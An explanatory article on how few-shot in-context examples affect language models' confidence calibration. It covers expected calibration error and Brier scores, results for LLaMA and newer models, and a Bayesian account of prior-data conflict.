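# Why a language model's confidence can become less reliable when it is given only a few examples

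## In-context examples, confidence and calibration

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. A user can have it classify a new case by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, the text that comes before the model's answer, followed by the new case without its label. This is called in-context learning, and each example is called a shot. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Adding shots usually makes the model's answers more accurate, but it doesn't always make the probabilities more reliable.

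In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had Meta's LLaMA-30B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model labelled 60.7% of them correctly with no examples in the prompt, 93.0% with one example and 96.4% with eight. Expected calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's probabilities and its accuracy, rose from 0.083 with no examples to 0.163 with one, then fell to 0.080 with eight. An appendix table with standard deviations gives the same accuracies but different calibration errors of 0.106, 0.339 and 0.287. The error rises with the first example in both tables, but it returns to about its starting level by the eighth only in the main table. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) report that calibration error also changes erratically in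 newer models as examples are added.

One example can make a classifier much better at its task but make its probabilities worse. One possible explanation comes from Bayesian statistics: the example may disagree with what the model had in effect assumed beforehand, which statisticians call prior-data conflict.

### From a prompt to a probability

The term "in-context learning" and the practice of counting examples as "shots" go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no examples. For a few-shot prompt, Brown and colleagues drew K examples at random from the task's training set, separated them with line breaks, and put the test case last, without its answer. K was typically 10 to 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window, while Zhang and colleagues use at most eight.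 Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) includes a two-shot prompt for classifying sentiment. The prompt labels "Subpar acting" as Negative and "Beautiful film" as Positive, then ends with "Amazing" and a blank label. The model assigns a probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary to fill the blank. The user compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" and takes the more probable label as the prediction and its probability as the model's confidence.

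A label's probability can be used as it is or rescaled. Suppose "Positive" gets 0.12, "Negative" gets 0.04, and the remaining 0.84 goes to words that are not labels. The raw confidence is 0.12. Most researchers would instead divide each label's probability by the sum over the allowed labels, which gives 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75 for "Positive" and 0.25 for "Negative". Zhao and colleagues do this for classification, and Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) do it for questions with four options in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. Labels that run over several tokens need more work. Dhar and colleagues arrange them in a tree, where "card_arrived" and "card_declined" share their opening tokens and then split, and run the model at successive branches to obtain each label's probability.

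Rescaling matters a lot when the number of examples varies. Even one example shows the model what an answer looks like, which can be enough to move probability from stray words onto the labels. Raw confidence then jumps, even though the model's preference between the labels may not have changed. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they used raw or rescaled probabilities, and their published figures do not show which.

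### Measuring the match between confidence and accuracy

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence can be taken at face value: of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. If fewer are right it is overconfident, and if more are right it is underconfident. (A stricter definition demands the same of every label's probability and not just the winner's. Work on in-context learning mostly uses the looser one.)

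No single answer can reveal any of this, since it is simply right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares averages:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

where n is the number of answers and nₘ the number in bin m. Take ten answers and two bins, one for confidence from 0.50 to 0.75 and one for anything higher. Four answers have confidence 0.60, and three of those are right, so the lower bin has an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. Six answers have confidence 0.90 and four of them are right, an accuracy of 0.667 and a gap of 0.233. Then

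ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20.

The lower bin is underconfident and the upper one overconfident, but ECE adds the sizes of the two gaps and ignores their direction. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten answers go into one bin, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70, so ECE drops to 0.08. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, show the direction by reporting mean confidence minus accuracy alongside ECE. Across eleven models and six question sets, they found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of nine points.

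ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy, as the 0.20 and the 0.08 illustrate. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the classifier's error rate. LLaMA-30B with one review in its prompt had an error rate of 0.070 and an ECE of 0.163, so at least 0.093 of that ECE, more than half, must come from underconfidence. The model was right more often than its probabilities implied, although people usually worry about the opposite.

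Raw label probabilities would tend to produce this result, however, and some other figures from Zhang and colleagues look raw too. They give LLaMA-30B's zero-shot confidence as 0.214 on a news task with four labels and 0.193 on CB, a task with three labels about whether a passage supports a statement. If the label probabilities had been rescaled to sum to 1, the highest would be at least 0.25 with four labels and 0.333 with three. But the model was right half the time on CB, so a mean confidence of 0.193 implies an ECE of at least 0.307. The reported ECE is 0.069, so it and the confidence figure cannot describe the same set of probabilities.

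The Brier score does without bins. It takes each answer's confidence p, subtracts the outcome y (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), squares the difference and averages:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) sums the squared errors over all the classes, which doubles the score when there are two labels, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

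The expected Brier score is lowest when the reported confidence equals the true probability of being right. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the reported confidence is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when p equals q. A score is called strictly proper if only the true probability minimises its expected value. ECE is not strictly proper, and it can rank two classifiers the wrong way round. Suppose both give the same ten answers, seven of them right. The first assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every answer, so its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.21. The second assigns 0.80 to the seven right answers and 0.60 to the three wrong ones, for an ECE of 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32 and a Brier score of 0.136. The first has a much better ECE, even though its constant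 confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that studies reporting only accuracy and ECE, as many do, cannot detect when a model's confidence is simply a constant equal to its test accuracy. Resin found a real example of the problem in image classifiers. A published method that replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, without rescaling the results to sum to one, cut miscalibration on ten-class images to a seventh of its former size. But it also more than doubled the Brier score and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0%. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude that calibration metrics should not be used to judge a finished system, only to diagnose one that a developer can still fix.

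That seems too strong for few-shot prompts. When one example lifts accuracy from 61% to 93%, the Brier score will very probably improve even if calibration gets worse, so a user learns little from the improvement about whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A sensible compromise is to split the score, as weather forecasters have long done, into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts tell cases apart, and uncertainty is the score that a constant forecast at the base rate would get. For the classifier that used 0.80 and 0.60, the score is 0.136 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.136.

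### Bayes' rule with one coin

In probability theory, Bayes' rule describes how to revise beliefs given new evidence. For example, a bag holds fair coins, which land heads half the time, and weighted coins, which land heads nine times in ten. Four in five of the coins are fair. Someone draws one without looking and starts to toss it.

The prior is the probability of each kind of coin before any toss, 0.8 for fair and 0.2 for weighted. The first toss comes up heads. The likelihood is the probability of that result for each kind of coin, 0.5 for fair and 0.9 for weighted. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. Here the products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives the revised probabilities, called the posterior, of 0.69 for fair and 0.31 for weighted.

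Because the coin could be either kind, the forecast for the next toss, called the posterior predictive, is the average of the two coins' chances of heads, with the posterior probabilities as weights: 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.62. Before any toss, the same average with the prior probabilities as weights was 0.58. After eight heads in a row, the probability that the coin is weighted is 0.96 and the forecast is 0.89.

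In the Bayesian reading of in-context learning, the kind of coin corresponds to the task, the tosses to the labelled examples, and the posterior predictive to the probabilities for the next label. The prior would have to come from pretraining, the model's initial training on a large body of text. The coin forecasts are calibrated if the bag has the composition that the prior assumes. In that case, among many drawn coins that land heads on the first toss, 62% will land heads on the next. If the composition is different, the forecasts may be badly wrong, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

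### Two senses of "calibration", two kinds of confidence

Papers on in-context learning use "calibration" to mean either matching a model's confidence to its accuracy or correcting its bias toward certain labels. Zhao and colleagues use it in the second sense. They found that a prompt can bias GPT-3 toward one label whatever the input. Given their two-shot sentiment prompt and the meaningless input "N/A", the model assigned Positive a probability of 61.8%. Their "contextual calibration" divides out this bias, and it raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They compare it to zeroing a weighing scale, and in a footnote they distinguish it from matching confidence to accuracy. Other papers also use the word this way. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025), for example, applies it to methods that discount over-represented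 labels and boost the rest.

Removing a model's tilt toward particular labels does not necessarily make its confidence match its accuracy. When Dhar and colleagues applied one such method to Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with randomly chosen examples, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 25.7% to 27.8%. Below, "calibration" means agreement between confidence and accuracy, and "label-bias correction" means removing the tilt.

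"Confidence" is also ambiguous, because researchers can either calculate it from token probabilities or ask the model to state how sure it is, and the two often disagree. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-based confidence on the same items. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the probabilities of the answer's tokens account for only 4.9% of the variance in the model's stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues compared several confidence measures on multiple-choice questions in seven languages and found token-based confidence the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. Preliminary tests in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) also favoured token probabilities. From here on, "confidence" alone means token-based confidence.

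Token confidence has a weakness that matters for few-shot prompts. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The answers' ranking by score also changed, and in 8 of 20 settings the change in text reversed whether token or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Their main tests used short free-form answers, with no list of options over which to rescale the scores, so the effect may well be smaller for a two-label task. Still, in-context examples are also text before the answer, so we should expect them to change confidence for reasons that have little to do with evidence about the task.

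The other difficulty is that companies selling models through an online interface often withhold token probabilities. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked their 15 commercial models to state their confidence as a number. The resulting Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, compared with 0.1875 for random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25%. We can't infer from these scores how reliable the same models' token probabilities would be. Evidence on token-based confidence comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download, with occasional exceptions such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Dhar and colleagues could obtain token probabilities.

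## How calibration error changes with the number of examples

The film-review result in the last section comes from a larger set of experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA at three sizes (7, 13 and 30 billion weights) and the 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They also tested Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat, three models in the LLaMA family that were trained further to follow instructions or chat. All of these models date from 2023 and today's are much stronger, so the results don't describe current models. For each test item, the researchers sampled k examples (k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8) from the task's training set. They ran each experiment ten times, averaged the results and computed ECE with ten bins.

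Four of the tasks are plain classification. AGNews sorts news stories into four topics, SST-2 is the film-review task, and RTE and CB ask whether one text supports another, with two and three labels. The other four (Strategy QA, Commonsense QA, OpenBook QA and World Tree) are question-answering tasks with fixed options, and there each example in the prompt includes a written explanation before its answer. LLaMA-30B's results were:

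| Task | Accuracy, 0 shots | 1 shot | 8 shots | ECE, 0 shots | 1 shot | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| CB | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.181 |
| RTE | 0.672 | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| AGNews | 0.370 | 0.830 | 0.855 | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| Strategy QA | 0.450 | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.152 |
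| Commonsense QA | 0.356 | 0.589 | 0.653 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.289 |
| OpenBook QA | 0.386 | 0.561 | 0.662 | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.191 |
| World Tree | 0.534 | 0.570 | – | 0.112 | 0.211 | – |

(Eight World Tree examples did not fit in the model's context window.)

The first example raises accuracy on all eight tasks and raises ECE on six of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models "tend to be first more miscalibrated and then calibrated", but SST-2 is the only task in this table where ECE rises and then falls all the way back. On CB and OpenBook QA it falls part of the way back, and on Commonsense QA it ends higher than it was after one example. On AGNews, ECE drops from 0.261 to 0.043 with the first example because the model's average confidence rises from 0.214 to 0.821 while its accuracy rises from 0.370 to 0.830. ECE on AGNews changes little after that.

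Small test sets inflate some of these errors, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average gap of about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/n) in a bin of n answers with accuracy a. The zero-shot accuracies on CB are all whole multiples of 1/56, which suggests that they were measured on the task's standard validation set of 56 items. For a calibrated model with 70% accuracy, the expected ECE on 56 answers is about 0.15 if they are spread evenly over ten bins and about 0.05 if they all fall in one. Measured ECE can therefore rise just because a model's confidences start to vary between items, and averaging over ten repeats doesn't remove the effect.

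The accuracies on RTE, AGNews and SST-2 are consistent with test sets of 277, 300 and 300 items. By the same formula, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.07 on RTE, 0.055 on AGNews and 0.04 on SST-2. The small rise on RTE could therefore be chance, and after one example LLaMA-30B was about as well calibrated on AGNews as the test could show. The rise on SST-2 is too large to be chance. On CB, the one-shot error is twice what chance would give, but the eight-shot error is barely above it. CB results also depend heavily on which example the model is given. One-shot accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.304 across the ten repeats.

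### Which way the error points

Accuracy sometimes reveals whether confidence was too high or too low, through the bound that the last section used without proof:

1. In an overconfident bin with mean confidence c and accuracy a, the gap c − a is at most 1 − a, which is the bin's error rate, because c cannot exceed 1.
2. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers and summing over the overconfident bins gives at most the error rate of the whole test set, so underconfidence must supply at least ECE minus the error rate.

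For LLaMA-30B on SST-2 with one example, underconfidence accounted for at least 0.093 of the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the ECE minus the error rate. Using the appendix's one-shot ECE of 0.339, that minimum would be 0.269. Under either figure, the model was underconfident about film reviews, which a cause that only inflates confidence cannot explain. With eight examples, the minimum is 0.080 − 0.036 = 0.044, still more than half of the ECE. Mistral's minimum with one example is 0.133 − 0.042 = 0.091, close to LLaMA-30B's. For LLaMA-7B with one example, the ECE of 0.142 is below the error rate of 0.201, so overconfidence could account for all of it.

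If the confidences are raw, as the last section suggested they might be, some of this low confidence may just come from the model giving probability to words that are not labels. Zhang and colleagues also report the entropy of the answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Four equally likely labels have an entropy of 1.39 in natural logarithms (or 2 bits), but LLaMA-30B's zero-shot entropy on AGNews was 3.92, so a lot of the probability must have been on other words. After one example, the entropy was 0.65.

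The SST-2 calibration errors, however, look more like real hesitation between labels than leakage, though they don't rule leakage out. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so for zero-shot LLaMA-2-7B on SST-2, with an accuracy of 0.530 and an ECE of 0.018, it is between 0.512 and 0.548. The ranges for the other four base models (those without instruction or chat tuning) also include values a little above 0.5. Rescaled confidence in a two-label task can't go below 0.5, and it would be just above that if a model had almost no preference between the labels. Raw probabilities could fall there only by coincidence, and the raw zero-shot confidences reported for LLaMA-30B on other tasks are all below 0.22. Rerunning the released code would settle the question.

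Zhang and colleagues drew their reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, for prompts with four examples, so no diagram shows the one-shot jump. The diagrams show that the models were consistently overconfident on the question-answering tasks, the opposite of their error on SST-2. On Commonsense QA and OpenBook QA, the 13B and 30B models gave nearly every answer a confidence above 0.8 but got only 56% to 65% of them right. A higher ECE therefore means too little confidence on SST-2 and too much on Commonsense QA, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover both.

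### Why zero-shot error can be low

Part of the rise in ECE comes from its low starting point. LLaMA-2-7B had its lowest ECE on SST-2, 0.018, with no examples, when its accuracy was 53% and guessing would give about 50%. A classifier that can't tell good reviews from bad ones is still well calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence near 0.5. The same is true to a lesser degree on Commonsense QA, where LLaMA-30B chose the right option out of five only 35.6% of the time with no examples, but its confidence was about as low as its accuracy, so its ECE was 0.048.

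The Brier score should still have improved with the first example. A constant confidence of 0.5 on a two-label task gives a score of 0.25. If LLaMA-30B had given every review a confidence of 0.77 after one example, about the lowest average its ECE allows, its score would have been 0.09, since 93% of its answers were right.

This may also explain why Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that calibration error fell steadily as examples were added. Zhang and colleagues note that this differs from their own results, and point out that their models, which have 30 billion weights or fewer, can be weak with no examples. A model that can do the task without examples is already confident enough to be miscalibrated, so its calibration error has less room to rise.

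### Instruction tuning

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning a model to follow instructions or chat makes it more accurate but considerably less calibrated, especially on question answering. Their classification results are more mixed. With eight examples, LLaMA-2-Chat had a higher ECE than the untuned LLaMA-2-7B on AGNews (0.127 against 0.053) and RTE (0.172 against 0.083), but a lower one on CB (0.170 against 0.222). The tuned model also had a lower ECE on SST-2 with one example (0.033 against 0.180).

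Tuning also changes how the first example affects ECE. Across the five base models and four classification tasks, ECE rose with the first example in 16 of 20 cases, and all four exceptions were on AGNews. Across the three tuned models, it rose in 5 of 11 cases. This count excludes Alpaca on CB, whose six listed accuracies are identical to LLaMA-7B's on RTE, which looks like a copying error. A likely reason for the difference is that tuned models need the first example less. With no examples, LLaMA-2-Chat already labelled 86.7% of film reviews correctly, and Vicuna 89.3%.

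Later comparisons without examples also disagree on whether instruction tuning raises or lowers calibration error. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised ECE in five pairs and lowered it in three, including two Qwen2.5 pairs where it fell by roughly half. The confidence measure is an approximation from free text, so these results are only loosely comparable with those based on token probabilities.

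Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to expect base models to be better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones. They sampled many answers to the same question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the fraction of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models instruction-tuned with reinforcement learning were not.

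Nakkiran and colleagues trace the calibration of base models to the training objective. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its prediction loss, which is what pretraining minimises. If the change is easy to learn, training should already have made it. They prove that calibration is equivalent to having no such improvements left, but they assume that pretraining finds the easy ones. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, so the argument no longer applies.

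This theory applies only when the model is well fitted to the kind of text in the test, which Nakkiran and colleagues consider plausible when that text makes up a reasonable share of the pretraining data. A labelled film review followed by another with its label missing may be too rare in that data for the model to fit it well. This could explain why calibration on SST-2 gets worse with one example, even though the models are base models and the answer is a single word.

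### Reasoning before the answer

The same theory predicts that a model will be less well calibrated when it writes out its reasoning before answering. To be calibrated, a model must be able to estimate in advance how likely it is to give each answer, which is hard when the answer depends on several sentences it hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning before answering did make base models poorly calibrated.

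Token probabilities have another problem here, because the model computes them after writing its explanation. If the explanation has already committed the model to an option, the next token is nearly certain even if the explanation is unsound. In one Commonsense QA item that Zhang and colleagues print, the question is what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do, and the right answer is "analyse". LLaMA-30B wrote that such a person "can go somewhere to see things" and chose "go somewhere" with a confidence of 0.97. LLaMA-7B made the same mistake with a confidence of 0.50.

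The rise in calibration error on the question-answering tasks is hard to attribute to the number of examples. The published prompts don't tell the model to explain its answers, but their examples include explanations. Going from zero examples to one may therefore have both given the model a solved case and led it to reason before answering. The classification tasks are the cleaner test because their prompts contain no explanations.

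Newer models designed to reason at length may behave differently. In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), all five reasoning models were among the six best calibrated of the twelve tested. These results don't contradict those for token probabilities, because they measure the confidence a model states, which can draw on the reasoning it has already written.

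### Newer models and more examples

In 2026, Dhar and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE with different numbers of examples. They rescaled the label probabilities to sum to one, so probability assigned to other words could not affect their results. For Phi-4-mini, accuracy generally rose with more examples and ECE fell only slightly on average, but individual tasks varied. On When2Call, which tests whether a model uses a software tool when it should, ECE got worse as examples were added, although accuracy was stable. On a task of detecting toxic comments, ECE fluctuated at the higher example counts.

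Dhar and colleagues plot these curves without listing the values, but two of their averages show roughly how flat the trend is. Over eight tasks and three small open-weight models, ECE before any correction was 19.0% for prompts with three to ten examples and 18.1% for prompts with five to fifteen. The ranges overlap, so the full decline is somewhat larger than this difference. Choosing better examples reduced ECE more than adding examples did. When they picked the examples most similar to the test item instead of random ones, ECE fell from 25.7% to 18.3% for Phi-4-mini, from 20.9% to 18.0% for Google's Gemma-4-E4B and from 10.2% to 8.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four of the tasks, it fell from 12.2% to 10.2%.

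The error in these models also seems to be mostly overconfidence. Confidence can't go below zero, so underconfidence can add no more to ECE than the model's accuracy. With random examples, Phi-4-mini got 26.4% right on Wildguard, a content-moderation task with 15 labels, and had an ECE of 46.5%, so at least 20 points of its ECE must come from overconfidence.

In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023, final version 2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues compared giving no examples with giving three on seven tasks, using Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned Google model with 783 million weights. They report a clear drop in ECE on only two tasks. The results for two of the other tasks, SST-2 and RTE, cannot be right. On SST-2 they report a zero-shot accuracy of 94.7% and an ECE of 0.907, which would require an average confidence below 0.15, but their log-likelihood figure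 for the same predictions implies that the model gave the correct label an average probability of at least 0.86. The RTE figures conflict in the same way.

On the remaining five tasks, calibration and performance tended to improve or worsen together. Examples improved the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, on intent detection (from 29.2 to 40.1) and hate speech (from 37.1 to 40.1), and ECE fell on both. On five-level film ratings and party manifestos, examples lowered F1 and ECE rose. On ANLI, a hard inference task, neither changed much. If Li and colleagues' ECE values for these five tasks are correct, Flan-T5 shows no trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The two bad values elsewhere in their results give some reason to doubt the rest.

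Two other papers find that examples help by some measures but not others. In one comparison in *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025), adding a few examples lowered the ECE of token probabilities from 0.447 to 0.235 and improved the Brier score from 0.419 to 0.308. But the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.713 to 0.584, where 0.5 is chance. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that more examples lowered ECE but not an alternative measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The suggested reason is that examples make a model more confident even on questions it cannot answer.

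### How general the rise and fall is

On one task, SST-2, expected calibration error rose with the first example in all five of Zhang and colleagues' base models, then fell at every further step up to eight examples. Across all four classification tasks, 13 of the 16 curves that rose with the first example were lower at eight examples than at one, some only slightly. Only six had returned to within 0.01 of their zero-shot level. Zhang and colleagues report that the error also rose and then fell when they repeated one example instead of adding new ones.

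For current models, the early part of the curve is mostly missing. Li and colleagues compare only zero examples with three, and Dhar and colleagues' published averages begin at three, so neither can show a jump at one. From three examples onward, error seems to decline slowly and unevenly in the 2026 results. In the 2023 results, error in base models rose early on every classification task except AGNews, for all five models tested. Dhar and colleagues see no predictable pattern in the 2023 results, which is fair for the tasks taken together but leaves out this early rise.

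## What Bayesian inference predicts when examples are few

To judge whether prior-data conflict could explain LLaMA's calibration curves, we can work out what an ideal Bayesian forecaster would do with the same examples. As examples are added, its calibration error also rises and then falls under some priors, but only falls under others. The error can rise even when the prior and the data don't conflict.

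### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model given labelled examples is in effect doing Bayesian inference, without having been trained to. They call a pattern that runs through a whole pretraining document a concept. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It can use the same ability on a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then stops after "Marie Curie was".

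In the formal version, each document has a concept θ drawn from a prior p(θ). The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. A model that has fitted this text perfectly forecasts the next label as

p(label | prompt) = Σ_θ p(label | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt)

This is the posterior predictive, the same weighted average as the coin forecast, with concepts in place of coins. If the concepts form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum. By Bayes' rule, each weight p(θ | prompt) is proportional to p(θ) × p(prompt | θ).

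Suppose the prompt really follows the concept θ*. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to θ* is roughly

[p(θ) / p(θ*)] × exp(n × r)

where r is the average, over examples, of the log of how probable the example is under θ divided by how probable it is under θ*. If a typical example is half as probable under θ, then r = −0.69. The relative weight of θ shrinks 32-fold after five examples and about 1,000-fold after ten, so the right concept soon dominates the average.

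Prompts complicate this because they don't look like pretraining documents. In a biography, "German" is usually followed by an occupation and rarely by another person's name, as it can be in a prompt. The joins between examples are improbable under every concept and can favor the wrong one. Xie and colleagues prove that, given unlimited examples, the model's top label is still the best possible one if each example carries more information about the concept than the joins and unusual openings obscure. They measure that information by summing, over the tokens of an example, the average log ratio of each token's probability under the right concept to its probability under a wrong one, so longer examples help.

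The proof assumes that the right concept is among those in the pretraining data and that the model has fitted those data exactly. It shows only which label gets the highest probability as the number of examples grows without bound. It does not cover how confident the model is after one example or eight.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, except when the pretraining text had only one concept or the prompts followed concepts absent from pretraining. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers fitted the pretraining text equally well (validation loss 1.33), but with 64 examples they scored 81.2% and 84.7% respectively. An LSTM, an older type of network, fitted slightly worse (1.35) but scored 95.8%. A good fit to pretraining text evidently doesn't determine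 how well a network handles prompts, which are rare in that text. This weakens the theory's assumption of an exact fit, because the theory relies on that fit for prompts.

Later work no longer depends on hidden Markov models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes pretraining as minimising the average loss over a distribution of tasks. The best predictor is then the Bayesian posterior predictive. A trained network need not apply Bayes' rule explicitly, but it inherits the assumptions built into its pretraining mixture. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can represent the posterior predictive if its internal states have a certain structure. Only tests on real models can show whether training produces such a transformer.

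### Why a Bayesian is calibrated on average

Suppose we draw a task from the forecaster's prior, then draw k labelled examples and a new case from that task. The forecaster uses D, the examples together with the new case's input, to compute the posterior predictive distribution over labels. It picks the most probable label and reports that label's probability, c, as its confidence.

1. Among all cases with exactly the same D, the chosen label is right with probability c. This is what a posterior predictive means when tasks really come from the prior.
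2. Now take every D for which the confidence is, say, 0.8. In each of them the label is right with probability 0.8, so it is right 80% of the time across all of them, in whatever proportions they occur.
3. The same holds for every other level of confidence, so ECE is zero, apart from chance variation in a finite test set.

In symbols, P(right | c) = E[P(right | D) | c] = E[c | c] = c. This argument doesn't depend on the number of examples, so it holds for zero, one or eight. *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) gives a similar proof, using the statistician Philip Dawid's definition of calibration, and notes that the average is over both the data and the parameters drawn from the prior.

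This is why the coin forecasts in the first section are calibrated, as long as the bag matches the prior. So if calibration error rises at low k on average over many tasks, either the tasks do not follow the prior, or the forecaster is wrong about how labels arise within a task, or it is not updating by Bayes' rule. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) isolates the effect of the prior in a simulation where every calculation was exact. Forecasts were calibrated when the parameters came from the prior and miscalibrated when they came from another distribution. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) similarly divides the error of in-context learning into the trained model's failure to generalise and the difficulty of identifying the task from a few examples.

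A benchmark such as SST-2, however, contains a single task, and even a forecaster with the right prior over all tasks can be miscalibrated on one of them. *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) shows this for a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution whose variance σ² is known but whose mean is uncertain. If the uncertainty about the mean has variance τ², the forecast has variance σ² + τ², which is larger than the true variance σ² until more data shrink τ² to zero. The paper concludes that calibration error is the wrong measure here. A user with one task would reasonably disagree, since they care how often the model is right on that task. But miscalibration on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model's prior is wrong in general.

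### A single wrong belief only fades

The simplest kind of prior-data conflict is a confident belief in the wrong value. Take a task with no inputs, where each label is positive with some fixed but unknown probability. Statisticians often describe beliefs about such a rate with a Beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as having already seen a positive and b negative labels. If s of the next n labels are positive, the forecast that the following one will be positive is

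(a + s) / (a + b + n)

With a Beta(18, 2) prior, the forecast starts at 18/20 = 0.9 and has the weight of 20 labels behind it. Suppose the true rate is 0.6. Then:

1. Among n labels, 0.6n are positive on average.
2. The average forecast is therefore (18 + 0.6n) / (20 + n).
3. The true rate can be written as (12 + 0.6n) / (20 + n).
4. Subtracting one from the other leaves an expected gap of 6 / (20 + n).

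The gap is 0.30 with no labels, 0.24 with five and 0.15 with 20. For any Beta(a, b) prior, the gap after n labels is the initial error multiplied by (a + b) / (a + b + n), so a stronger prior slows the decline but can't turn it into a rise. This kind of conflict predicts that calibration is worst with no examples. But for LLaMA-30B, the first example lowered ECE on only two of eight tasks, AGNews and Strategy QA.

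*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) reports the same fading of the prior's influence in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. One version had only the prior it learned in training. The other also received 20 related datasets in its context, from which it could infer the right prior. On a classification task with five examples, only the version given the related datasets matched the ideal Bayesian forecast. With 20 examples, both came close.

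Random variation in the examples can make the gap between the forecast and the true rate rise slightly and then fall, even when the prior's average is exactly right. With a Beta(3, 2) prior the forecast starts at 0.6. If the true rate happens to be 0.6 too, the initial gap is zero, and any change in the forecast moves it away from the true rate. The number of positive labels among n examples has variance 0.6 × 0.4 × n = 0.24n, so the typical (root-mean-square) gap is √(0.24n) / (5 + n). This is 0.11 with five labels and 0.09 with 20.

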